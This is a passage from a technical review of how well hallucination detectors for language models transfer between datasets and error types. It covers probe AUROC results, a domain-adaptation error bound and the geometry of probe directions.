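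The team also trained probes to distinguish correct answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer. They trained the probes under one kind of prompt and tested them under another, and accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. The probes did transfer between prompts, but the class of error and the source of the questions stayed the same. Any two kinds of prompt also shared 29% to 47% of their errors, which may have made the test easier. The result suggests that the probes learned more than the wording of a prompt, but it doesn't show that they would catch errors caused by lack of knowledge.

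An earlier paper, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing detectors on a different type of hallucination from the one they were trained on. The team trained classifiers on wrong answers that Mistral had written on request, then tested them on errors that models made despite knowing the answer. These classifiers always did worse than ones trained on the model's own errors. But the requested answers differed from those errors in both origin and cause, so either difference could explain the worse results. In a separate test, a classifier sorted answers into correct, lacking knowledge, and wrong despite knowledge. Its accuracy was 60% to 70% when the prompt included other wrong answers and about 50% under milder prompts, compared with 33% for guessing.

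Errors despite knowledge also occur in newer models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and, separately, asked about the two facts that determined the right choice. One Claude configuration answered both factual questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it chose the wrong scientist.

Simhi and colleagues classed 9% to 43% of errors despite knowledge as highly certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty.

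### Errors that rephrasing corrects

Kim and colleagues use a looser test of knowledge in their October 2026 study. They ask the model each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people say that Moses took two of each animal on the ark, although they know it was Noah. If every answer is wrong, they call the error a confabulation, unless the model expresses uncertainty at least once.

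A test that requires one right answer is much easier to pass than one that requires six out of six. Llama 3.1 8B answered the typical semantic illusion correctly under only 13% of paraphrases. If six independent attempts each had that chance of success, all six would fail about 43% of the time, and *HACK* would class the question as one the model couldn't answer. The terms "error despite knowledge" and "semantic illusion" are therefore not interchangeable.

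Kim and colleagues ran 14 published detection and correction methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table shows the averages for the methods based on uncertainty. The right-hand column uses labels from a test that also included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Measure | Without the "I don't know" instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that rephrasing corrects: missed by detectors | 36% | 36% |
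| Errors that it doesn't correct: missed by detectors | 34% | 50% |
| Errors that rephrasing corrects: fixed by correction methods | 30% | 30% |
| Errors that it doesn't correct: fixed by correction methods | 4% | 2% |

The split is much better at predicting which errors a method can fix than which it can detect. Even the 14-point gap in missed errors with the "I don't know" instruction is uncertain, because the miss rates varied widely between methods.

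This can be consistent with the finding that unassociated hallucinations are easy to detect. A model that knows nothing about a person should stay wrong however the question is phrased, but errors that rephrasing doesn't correct can include both guesses that change each time and false facts that the model has learned firmly. Adding the "I don't know" instruction cut these errors' share of wrong answers from 36% to 4%, and most of the rest became admissions of uncertainty. The remaining 4% probably contain a higher proportion of firmly learned errors, which would explain why detectors missed half of them.

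These labels also raise a circularity problem, because an error that rephrasing corrects should be easier to fix by changing the prompt. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrases. This rules out leaked paraphrases as the explanation, but a simpler explanation remains possible, which is that some wrong answers are only slightly more probable than the right one, so almost any disturbance can correct them.

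The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers about how to classify errors, before showing them the new categories. When asked which dimensions matter most, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose the cause of the error. Error type was among the less popular options, each chosen by 41% to 50%. Of the 24, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

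## How much accuracy detectors lose on data they were not trained on

Hallucination detectors usually do much worse on data they were not trained on. Classifiers that read a model's activations often fall from an AUROC of about 0.8 on data like their training data to between 0.5 and 0.6 on another dataset. But most of these tests changed the subject, the task and the labelling rules together, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from the type of error. In the published test that came closest to isolating the type of error, the loss was large for one of three types and almost zero for the other two.

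Some datasets are hard even for a detector trained on them, so a low score on new data doesn't always mean the detector has lost accuracy. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested detectors separately on each of 17 datasets. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden-state classifier called SAPLMA scored 0.93 on tool use but only 0.67 on summaries. If a version trained on tool use also scored 0.67 on summaries, it would have lost nothing from the change of data. The fairest comparison is therefore with a detector trained on the new data.

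### From three RAGTruth tasks to Wikipedia questions

RAGTruth's answers come from three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) trained or tuned detectors on these answers and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROCs below are for LLaMA-2 7B, whose errors occurred naturally in both datasets.

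| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP, which compares use of the supplied text with use of stored knowledge | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The scores on RAGTruth are misleadingly high because detectors could use the type of task as a shortcut. Dubanowska and colleagues built a trivial classifier that flags every business description and nothing else. Their figures imply that the test set had 150 answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the business descriptions, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. The classifier therefore catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 sound answers (12%). For a yes-or-no classifier, AUROC is (1 + recall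 − false-alarm rate)/2, which gives 0.71 here. A probe could easily learn the same shortcut, because only the prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON, a structured format, and a linear probe identified these prompts perfectly.

SQuAD has no business descriptions, so the shortcut is useless there. The team also trained a probe on each RAGTruth task separately.

| Trained on | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | SQuAD |
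|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Business descriptions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

These probes averaged only 0.58 on their own task and 0.52 on the other two RAGTruth tasks. They all used the layer that had worked best for the three tasks combined. With the best layer for each task, they scored 0.64 to 0.69 on their own task, still well below 0.80. Much of the drop from 0.80 to 0.51 therefore probably comes from losing the shortcut, not from losing an ability to detect hallucinations.

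Other differences could explain the rest. The datasets cover different subjects, and human annotators marked the errors in RAGTruth, while Llama-3 70B judged the SQuAD answers against reference answers. The mix of error types may also differ, but these scores don't separate the types.

Even a detector without a trained classifier can lose accuracy on new data if users must tune its settings, as they must with ReDeEP. On Llama-3 8B's answers in a third dataset, Dolly, ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, its score fell only from 0.75 with settings chosen on RAGTruth to 0.72 with settings chosen on Dolly, perhaps because the differences between tasks still helped it.

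### Six subjects with different tasks

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether a small set of "hallucination neurons" could reveal errors on any subject. They estimated how strongly each neuron in a model's feed-forward layers affects the rest of the network by multiplying its activation by the size of its output weights (a × ‖w‖). They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of its own weights to zero, which kept only the neurons that best predicted wrong answers.

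The researchers trained classifiers on six datasets for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested every classifier on all six datasets. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the dataset a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others. The gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.29 across the models.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
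| Legal | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The code classifiers were weak even on code, but they don't account for the gap. With code excluded, the classifiers average 0.82 on the kind of data they were trained on and 0.59 on other data.

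Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucinations on different subjects involve different neurons. However, most of their datasets don't test for hallucination in the usual sense. Only the general questions, from TriviaQA, require the model to supply a fact in its own words. The financial task is to label the sentiment of a sentence, the moral task is to judge an action, and the code task is to decide whether code has a security flaw. The legal and science tasks are multiple-choice. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's earnings as positive is wrong, but it hasn't fabricated anything. The experiment therefore shows that signs of a wrong answer carry over poorly between tasks, but it provides little evidence about transfer between types of hallucination.

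The format of the tasks may also explain why detectors transferred best between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest the reason is that both subjects require structured logical reasoning, but a simpler possibility is that both tasks use multiple-choice questions.

Some classifiers did worse than guessing. For example, one trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions for the model Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that some neurons predict errors in one subject and correct answers in another. But the test sets had as few as 26 answers. If half of 26 answers were wrong, a classifier that guessed could easily score between 0.27 and 0.73. A few extreme scores are also unsurprising among 150 cross-dataset results.

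Retraining a classifier on the same data with a different random seed also changed which neurons it used. Of the neurons used by at least one of the two versions, on average only 47% were used by both. Two datasets could therefore yield different neurons even if the underlying signal were similar. Switching off the chosen neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so they seem to mark errors rather than cause them.

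### From medical to general questions and back

Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B to judge whether an answer is a hallucination. They trained versions of this detector, HaluCheck, on MedHallu (9,000 examples), HaluEval (8,000 examples) or both. HaluEval covers general knowledge, and according to *CHORD* (2026), each question comes with a passage, a correct answer and a hallucinated one.

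| Training data | MedHallu F1 | MedHallu accuracy | HaluEval F1 | HaluEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0.499 | 57% | 0.726 | 73% |
| MedHallu only | 0.729 | 78% | 0.627 | 59% |
| HaluEval only | 0.675 | 64% | 0.793 | 79% |
| Both | 0.759 | 78% | 0.733 | 77% |

(The paper also gives 0.753 for the last F1, but only 0.733 fits its precision and accuracy if half of the test answers were hallucinations.)

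Training on MedHallu alone lowered the detector's accuracy on HaluEval from the original model's 73% to 59%. Training on HaluEval alone raised accuracy on MedHallu from 57% to 64%, while training on MedHallu itself raised it to 78%.

The detector trained on MedHallu did poorly on HaluEval mainly because it wrongly flagged about half of the correct answers, compared with a quarter for the original model. Its precision and F1 imply that it caught about 69% of the hallucinations, roughly as many as the original model. Its F1 was 0.627, lower than the 0.667 that results from flagging every answer when half of the answers are hallucinations.

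Training on both datasets avoided the worst failures, although accuracy on HaluEval was slightly lower than after training on HaluEval alone. The combined set was about twice as large, so its advantage on new data may come partly from size. The MedHallu-only detector's scores on MedHallu are identical to those in another table for a version trained on a different selection of examples, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

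Pandit and colleagues also tested the version trained on both datasets on PubMedQA questions from HaluBench. MedHallu's questions come from PubMedQA too, but its wrong answers were produced differently. Training raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on MedHallu but by only 2.5 points on the HaluBench questions, from 55.2% to 57.7%. A difference in subject alone therefore can't explain why so little of the improvement carried over. The result also doesn't show that the cause is how the wrong answers were produced, because the types of error may differ too.

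The swap between MedHallu and HaluEval changes even more, including the subject, the form of the questions, the model that wrote the wrong answers, and probably the mix of hallucination types. It also doesn't test training on fabrications, because MedHallu contains only 49 of them.

### Other changes of data

Many studies use the same basic design, so they can't isolate the effect of hallucination type either. For example, *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) trains each detector on one of six datasets and tests it on the other five.

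Detectors can also lose accuracy when the standard for judging errors changes. *RAGognizer* (2026) trained a detector on errors judged against a supplied text, then tested it on questions without one. All the detectors in the comparison did much worse without a text, but the RAGognizer detector still ranked second, behind a larger evidence checker, so its training carried over in part.

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made checkers on scientific peer reviews containing planted errors. Four checkers were 51% to 52% accurate on whole reviews, about the same as guessing. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on similar reviews reached 84%, so the errors were detectable. But reviews also mix factual claims with opinions, and checking them requires evidence from a long technical paper, so the type of error is only one of several differences from the checkers' training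 data.

The effect of changing the model depends on whether the new model writes the text or produces the activations that the probe reads. When Obeso and colleagues had one model read text that another had written, the probe's score usually changed by only 0.02 to 0.04. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on the activations of the model Goat-7B did much worse on those of Llama 2 than a probe trained on Llama 2 itself.

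### Leaving one type out of training

*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) came closest to changing only the type of error. The researchers took 1,000 sound responses from each of three sets of conversations and had a language model write three kinds of wrong response to replace each one. In their example, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". In the sound response, the assistant identifies it as a 2010 Chris Brown song and says it isn't sure what "3x" means.

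| Type in the study | Wrong response | Closest of the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent entity | LeBron James sings it, it came out in 2010, and the meaning is unclear | Misattribution |
| Irrelevant content | "3x" means three times in mathematics | Misinterpretation |
| Nonsensical response | Chris Brown sings it and it came out in 2010 | Misinterpretation or incomplete information |

None of these examples is a fabrication, since LeBron James is a real person.

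The team fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on sound responses and all three types of wrong response. They then retrained it with one type left out and tested it on that type. In a separate test, they kept all three types but trained on one set of conversations and tested on another. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three sets of conversations and the six language models that wrote the wrong responses.

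| Type tested | All types in training, same conversations | This type left out | All types in training, different conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent entity | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Nonsensical response | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

For wrong names and other entities, F1 fell more than twice as much when the type was left out of training as when the conversations were changed. Leaving the type out lowered F1 most on OpenDialKG, a set of conversations about films, books, sport and music, from 0.86 to 0.45. If the test had equal numbers of sound and wrong responses, as its other results suggest, the detector caught only about 30% to 40% of the wrong entities.

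A smaller training set can't explain this, because leaving out either of the other types removed just as many examples and made almost no difference. A better explanation is that irrelevant and nonsensical responses resemble each other. A detector trained on one learns to flag responses that don't fit the conversation, which also helps it catch the other. "LeBron James sings it" fits the conversation but names the wrong person, so training on either type does little to help a detector catch it.

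This is good evidence that hallucination type can matter even when the conversations and the writer stay the same. Xie and colleagues describe the loss on unseen types as small, but their average combines a large loss on one type with almost no change on two others.

The size of the loss also depended on which models generated the training examples. On OpenDialKG, detectors trained on a mix of responses from several models had an average F1 of 0.76 on unseen wrong entities, compared with 0.45 for detectors trained on responses from a single model, even though the mixed training sets were no larger. The single-model scores ranged from 0.18 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.71 for Mixtral-Large. Some of the apparent effect of hallucination type may therefore come from detectors learning patterns specific to one model's responses.

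Each detector in the study still trained on two types of hallucination, so the results don't show what it would learn from one alone. F1 also doesn't show whether a detector only needed a lower threshold. The planted errors may be easier to sort into types than natural ones.

### Scores by type without training by type

Several studies train a detector on mixed types of error and report its recall on each type. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), a detector tested on RAGTruth caught 76% of evident baseless information and 83% of subtle baseless information, but only 16% of evident conflicts with the input and 18% of subtle ones. The paper suggests that baseless information is easier to catch because it adds material that is not in the input.

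That ranking doesn't hold for every task. A different detector, in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), also caught baseless information more often than evident conflicts in answers to questions and in summaries, but it caught evident conflicts more often in business descriptions. Comparing types on a single task could therefore give a ranking that doesn't apply to other tasks.

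*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tested a detector for models that describe images on a dataset it was not trained on. The AUROC was 0.73 for wrong objects, 0.77 for wrong attributes and 0.66 for wrong relations. Without scores from detectors trained on each type, we can't tell whether the detector transfers badly to wrong relations or whether wrong relations are harder to detect.

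### What a type-only test would need

None of these studies trains a detector on only one type of hallucination and then tests it on each of the others using the same questions. No published experiment appears to have done this, though the design would be fairly simple.

1. **Matched questions.** Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, one of each type. The same models write all the wrong answers, with similar lengths and styles.
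2. **Checked labels.** People who haven't seen the requested type label each wrong answer, and the researchers drop questions where an answer fits another type or several types.
3. **Separate questions for testing.** No question appears in both training and test data, so a detector can't succeed by remembering the correct answer.
4. **Equal numbers.** Each of four detectors trains on one type, with the same number of wrong answers and the same correct answers as the others.
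5. **A train-by-test matrix.** Each detector is scored on all four types against one shared set of correct answers, which gives 16 AUROCs.

Let A(i, j) be the AUROC of a detector trained on hallucination type i and tested on type j. The loss from training on the wrong type is A(j, j) − A(i, j). Suppose a detector trained on fabrications scores 0.90 on fabrications and 0.60 on incomplete answers, while a detector trained on incomplete answers scores 0.65 on them. Training on the wrong type then accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.30 drop. The other 0.25 arises because incomplete answers are harder than fabrications for this kind of detector.

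If the test had 500 wrong answers of each type and 500 correct answers, an AUROC near 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.03. Producing 500 fabrications may take extra checking and revision, because MedHallu's generator worked better when it chose the type of hallucination itself.

The test should include a classifier that sees only the text. *PARALLAX* (2026) uses this control because a probe that does no better than a text classifier may be picking up phrasing instead of a sign of hallucination. Testing on a writer left out of the training data would show how much a detector depends on a particular writer's style.

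Researchers could run a partial version of this test on existing data. Within each task in *RAGTruth* (2024), they could train a detector on answers that conflict with the source text and test it on answers that add baseless information, or the reverse, leaving out answers that contain both. This would test whether detection carries over between contradiction and unsupported addition, rather than between misattribution and fabrication. The two groups of answers would also come from different questions, so they wouldn't match exactly.

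HalluPeer has nine types of planted hallucination and enough reviews to train a detector on each type separately. But Lin and colleagues planted each type only in sentences that suited it. Number errors, for instance, appear only in sentences that contain numbers, so a fair test would need to compare those sentences with unaltered ones that also contain numbers.

### The main transfer results

In the table, the score before each arrow is for familiar data, and the score after it is for the changed test. Both HaluCheck scores are for the same test set, but the first is from the version trained on that dataset.

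| Test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues: RAGTruth to SQuAD | Subject, mix of tasks and labelling method; perhaps type | AUROC 0.80 → 0.51 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues: between RAGTruth tasks | Subject and task; perhaps type | AUROC 0.58 → 0.52 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi: between six datasets | Subject, task and what counts as an error | AUROC 0.78 → 0.56 |
| Pandit and colleagues: MedHallu to HaluEval | Subject, question form and writer; probably type | F1 0.79 → 0.63 |
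| Pandit and colleagues: HaluEval to MedHallu | Subject, question form and writer; probably type | F1 0.73 → 0.68 |
| Xie and colleagues: between sets of conversations | Subject and task | F1 0.94 → 0.87 |
| Xie and colleagues: wrong entities left out of training | Type | F1 0.88 → 0.64 |
| Xie and colleagues: irrelevant content left out | Type | F1 0.97 → 0.95 |
| Xie and colleagues: nonsensical responses left out | Type | F1 0.96 → 0.96 |
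| Simhi and colleagues: between kinds of prompt | Prompt that led to the error | Loss of less than 5 percentage points |
| Obeso and colleagues: between models' outputs | Model that wrote the text | AUROC usually within 0.02–0.04 |

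## Why a learned boundary for one type can miss another

A detector trained on labelled answers learns a boundary between answers it flags and answers it passes. For a linear probe, this boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The boundary can fail on another type of hallucination because the new answers are unlike the training answers, the types occur in different proportions, or a feature that marked errors in the training data indicates something else in the new data. A change in the answers' subject or origin can cause the same three problems, so finding one of them doesn't show that the type of error is responsible.

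### Three ways a boundary can fail

Suppose a probe is trained on invented drug trials that all contain patient numbers and percentages. The false claim that aspirin blocks calcium channels contains neither, so its activations may lie in a region where the probe had few training examples. In that region, the probe extends a boundary that was fitted to trials. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) plotted a model's activations on seven sets of questions. Biology and mathematics formed their own clusters, and the activations differed more visibly between tasks than between right and wrong answers. The plot doesn't show whether types of error would also form separate clusters.

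The proportions of hallucination types in the training data matter even when every type is included. A detector trained on MedHallu, whose hallucinations are mostly misinterpretations, could miss most of the errors in a hospital where invented facts were more common.

Precise detail, for example, might mean different things for different types of hallucination. Invented trials are full of exact figures, so a detector trained on them could learn to treat exact figures as a warning sign. That detector would rate "It reduces swelling" as one of the safest answers because it contains no figures, even though its lack of detail makes it a poor answer.

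Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, describes a similar problem for detectors that use sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the meaning of a text. An answer that describes the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 as correcting protein folding uses words that a correct answer wouldn't, which moves its embedding away from those of correct answers. But an answer that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has an embedding close to that of the correct answer, Canberra. A normal position is therefore good evidence against errors that bring in foreign content, but almost no evidence against errors that swap one name for another. Both errors are misattributions, so a feature's meaning can change even within one of the four types.

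A detection score can also reverse, so that it tends to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. *HalluScan* tested six detection methods on four small models. Across all 600 answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly below chance (0.5), before the researchers flipped its scores. They suggest that small models agree on common misconceptions but phrase correct answers in varied ways. This explanation is doubtful, because semantic entropy was above chance (0.55) on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions. The reversal was strongest (0.30) on ARC-Challenge, a science test where only five of the 200 answers were wrong.

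### A limit on the error after transfer

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs plus a rule for labelling them, so invented trials and incomplete answers would count as two domains even if the questions were the same. With S for the training data and T for the new data, the limit is:

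ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

- **ε_S(h) and ε_T(h)** are the error rates of detector h on the two sets of data.
- **½d(S, T)** measures how different the answers look. Take any two detectors of the permitted kind, such as two linear probes, and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. This term is the largest such gap that any pair produces.
- **λ** is the lowest total error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single permitted detector could achieve.

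The published version adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow. Without that term, if a detector misclassifies 10% of the training domain, the largest gap is 0.15 and λ is 0.12, its error rate on the new data is at most 37%.

The proof compares h with h*, the detector that achieves λ. On the new data, T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S. On S, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these bounds gives the limit, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

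Unfamiliar answers and changed proportions raise d, while a feature whose meaning changes can raise λ. The hidden score that Yeats and colleagues tested tends to be high for irrelevant answers and low for incoherent ones. Suppose this score perfectly separated both types from sound answers, and half of each test set were hallucinations. A detector with one cut-off on the score could catch every irrelevant answer but would miss every incoherent one, so λ would be 0.5. A detector that flagged both very high and very low scores would reduce λ to zero. A high λ can therefore mean that the detector is too simple rather than that the two types have nothing in common.

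Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the difference between domains without labels, by training a classifier to tell them apart. For hallucination detectors, this difference can be so large that the limit is useless. Dubanowska and colleagues found that a linear probe could perfectly recognise the business descriptions in RAGTruth. One permitted detector could therefore flag all the business descriptions and nothing else, while another flagged nothing. The two would disagree on every business description and on none of the other answers, so the gap would be 1 and the limit would allow an error rate of 100%. A test that changed only the type of error would give a smaller gap, of at most 0.5 if the same sound answers made up half of both test sets.

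### How the angle between two types affects AUROC

A simpler model of linear probes predicts how well a particular detector will do, which the limit doesn't. Suppose the activations of sound answers are normally distributed, with the same spread in every direction. Hallucinations of type A have the same distribution, except that its centre is d standard deviations away. The best linear probe scores each answer by its position along the line between the two centres.

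1. Sound answers have an average score of 0 and hallucinations an average score of d. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1.
2. Draw one answer of each kind at random. The hallucination's score minus the sound answer's score has an average of d and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2.
3. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d/√2). Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its average.

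Suppose type B lies as far from the sound answers as type A does, but at an angle θ to type A's direction. A probe trained on type A measures only the part of type B's shift that lies along the probe's own direction, which is d cos θ. The spread stays the same because the clouds are round, so the AUROC on type B is Φ(cos θ · d/√2).

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.834 in real models for probes that used only the direction between the two centres, which corresponds to d = 1.37. The table shows what the formula then gives for a second type.

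| Cosine | Angle | AUROC on the second type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 32° | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.69 |
| 0.12 | 83° | 0.55 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.50 |
| −0.095 | 95° | 0.46 |

A single probe may detect both types even when a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.12, a probe that points halfway between them is about 42° from each and has an AUROC of 0.77 on both. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real probes for false statements and lies. Some probes trained on one kind did poorly on others, but a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each.

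One of those probes had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Its training data came from a model instructed to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements in that data were labelled as lies because they broke the instruction. A score that far below chance can therefore result from a change in the labelling rule.

By the same formula, how well a probe detects each type depends on the mix of types in training. Suppose the directions of A and B are at right angles, and B makes up a share q of the hallucinations in training. A probe that points from the average sound answer to the average hallucination has a cosine of q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) with B's direction. With equal shares, its AUROC is 0.75 on both types. If B's share is 20%, its AUROC is 0.59 on B and 0.83 on A.

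### Nearly perpendicular directions in real models

Lee and colleagues gave prewritten right and wrong answers to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The answers came from TruthfulQA and two conversation datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. For each dataset, they subtracted the average activations for right answers from those for wrong answers to find the direction in which the activations shifted.

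Removing this direction from the activations lowered the AUROC to 0.499, about chance. But a probe that could use every direction reached 0.952, compared with 0.834 for the shift alone, so the formula describes only part of what a full probe learns. It fits that part fairly well. The measured distance between the centres averaged 1.52 standard deviations, for which the formula gives an AUROC of 0.86, close to the measured 0.834.

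The cosines between datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 and averaged 0.12. Two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013, so the datasets do share something. By the formula, however, this overlap gives an AUROC of only about 0.55. Retraining helped only partly; a Mistral-7B probe adapted to 500 labelled examples from the new dataset averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

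To test whether the cause was the type of hallucination or some quirk of the datasets, Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into halves with different question categories. The directions for the two halves had an average cosine of 0.849, about seven times the figure between datasets. They infer that different types of hallucination, such as lack of knowledge and exaggeration of a source, have different geometry inside the model.

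The comparison rules out small samples as the main reason for the low cosines, since each half of TruthfulQA had fewer examples than either of the other datasets. But it's weak evidence about hallucination types. The two halves share a format and a way of producing wrong answers, so their directions would probably align even if the probes had learned only those features. The researchers also didn't label errors by type. To separate the effect of type from that of the dataset, they would need to compare two types within one dataset, or one type across two datasets.

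Their own pilot study shows that the cosine can be low even when the subject stays the same. On TruthfulQA, they took the direction from prewritten answers and tested it on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated. The cosine between the directions for prewritten and generated answers was −0.095, and the AUROC was 0.477. That AUROC is close to the 0.46 in the table above, although any cosine near zero would predict a score near 0.5. The main change was where the answers came from. The model's own errors may also have been of different types, but nobody checked whether they were.

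A change of task can have the same effect. Azizian and colleagues found cosines below 0.5 between most of their probes, all trained on natural errors by the same model. The main exception was the pair trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge sets, which had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports cosines below 0.16 between ARC-Challenge and a biology exam for three of its five models. Both are multiple-choice science tests, so they probably don't involve very different types of error.

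The figures from Lee and colleagues also come from only three datasets and from models much smaller than the leading ones. They are absolute values, so a reported 0.12 could be a cosine of 0.12, for which the formula gives 0.55, or of −0.12, for which it gives 0.45.

The plain cosine between two probes' weights can also be misleading because activations vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose two probes use only two features, with weights (1, 3) and (1, 0). Their cosine is only 0.32, but if the second feature hardly varies between answers, both probes rank the answers almost identically.

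Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) give a more general formula in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where s is the shift along the probe's direction divided by the spread along it. The formula holds for clouds of any shape, as long as the scores are normally distributed. The paper also tests a cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the new data vary more. Across eight combinations of model, layer and subject, this cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the plain cosine explained between 6% and 72%. The plain cosine did track transfer in the data from Lee and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.86, but that correlation is based on only six transfers.

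### When hallucinations become rarer or more common

A detector can seem to fail on new data even if it separates hallucinations from sound answers as well as before. Suppose it catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of sound answers. The table shows its results on 1,000 answers when half are hallucinations and when only 2% are.

| | 50% hallucinations | 2% hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
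| Hallucinations | 500 | 20 |
| Hallucinations caught | 400 | 16 |
| Sound answers flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Precision | 89% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

The AUROC is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are. F1 falls only because there are more sound answers.

*HalluScan* shows how strongly this can affect a transfer test. The researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others. Of the 200 answers per dataset, 2.5% were hallucinations on ARC-Challenge, 74% on Natural Questions and 93% on TruthfulQA. The table gives the average F1 of the six methods, and the last row is calculated from these hallucination rates for comparison.

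| Threshold chosen on | Tested on ARC-Challenge | Tested on Natural Questions | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The F1 scores for thresholds transferred between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA mostly reflect how common hallucinations were in each dataset, so they provide almost no evidence about transfer between types. The thresholds seem to transfer very well, but flagging every answer would have scored higher on both datasets. Even the threshold chosen on TruthfulQA did worse on that dataset than flagging everything, although it was supposed to maximise F1.

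### Why transfer can be better in one direction

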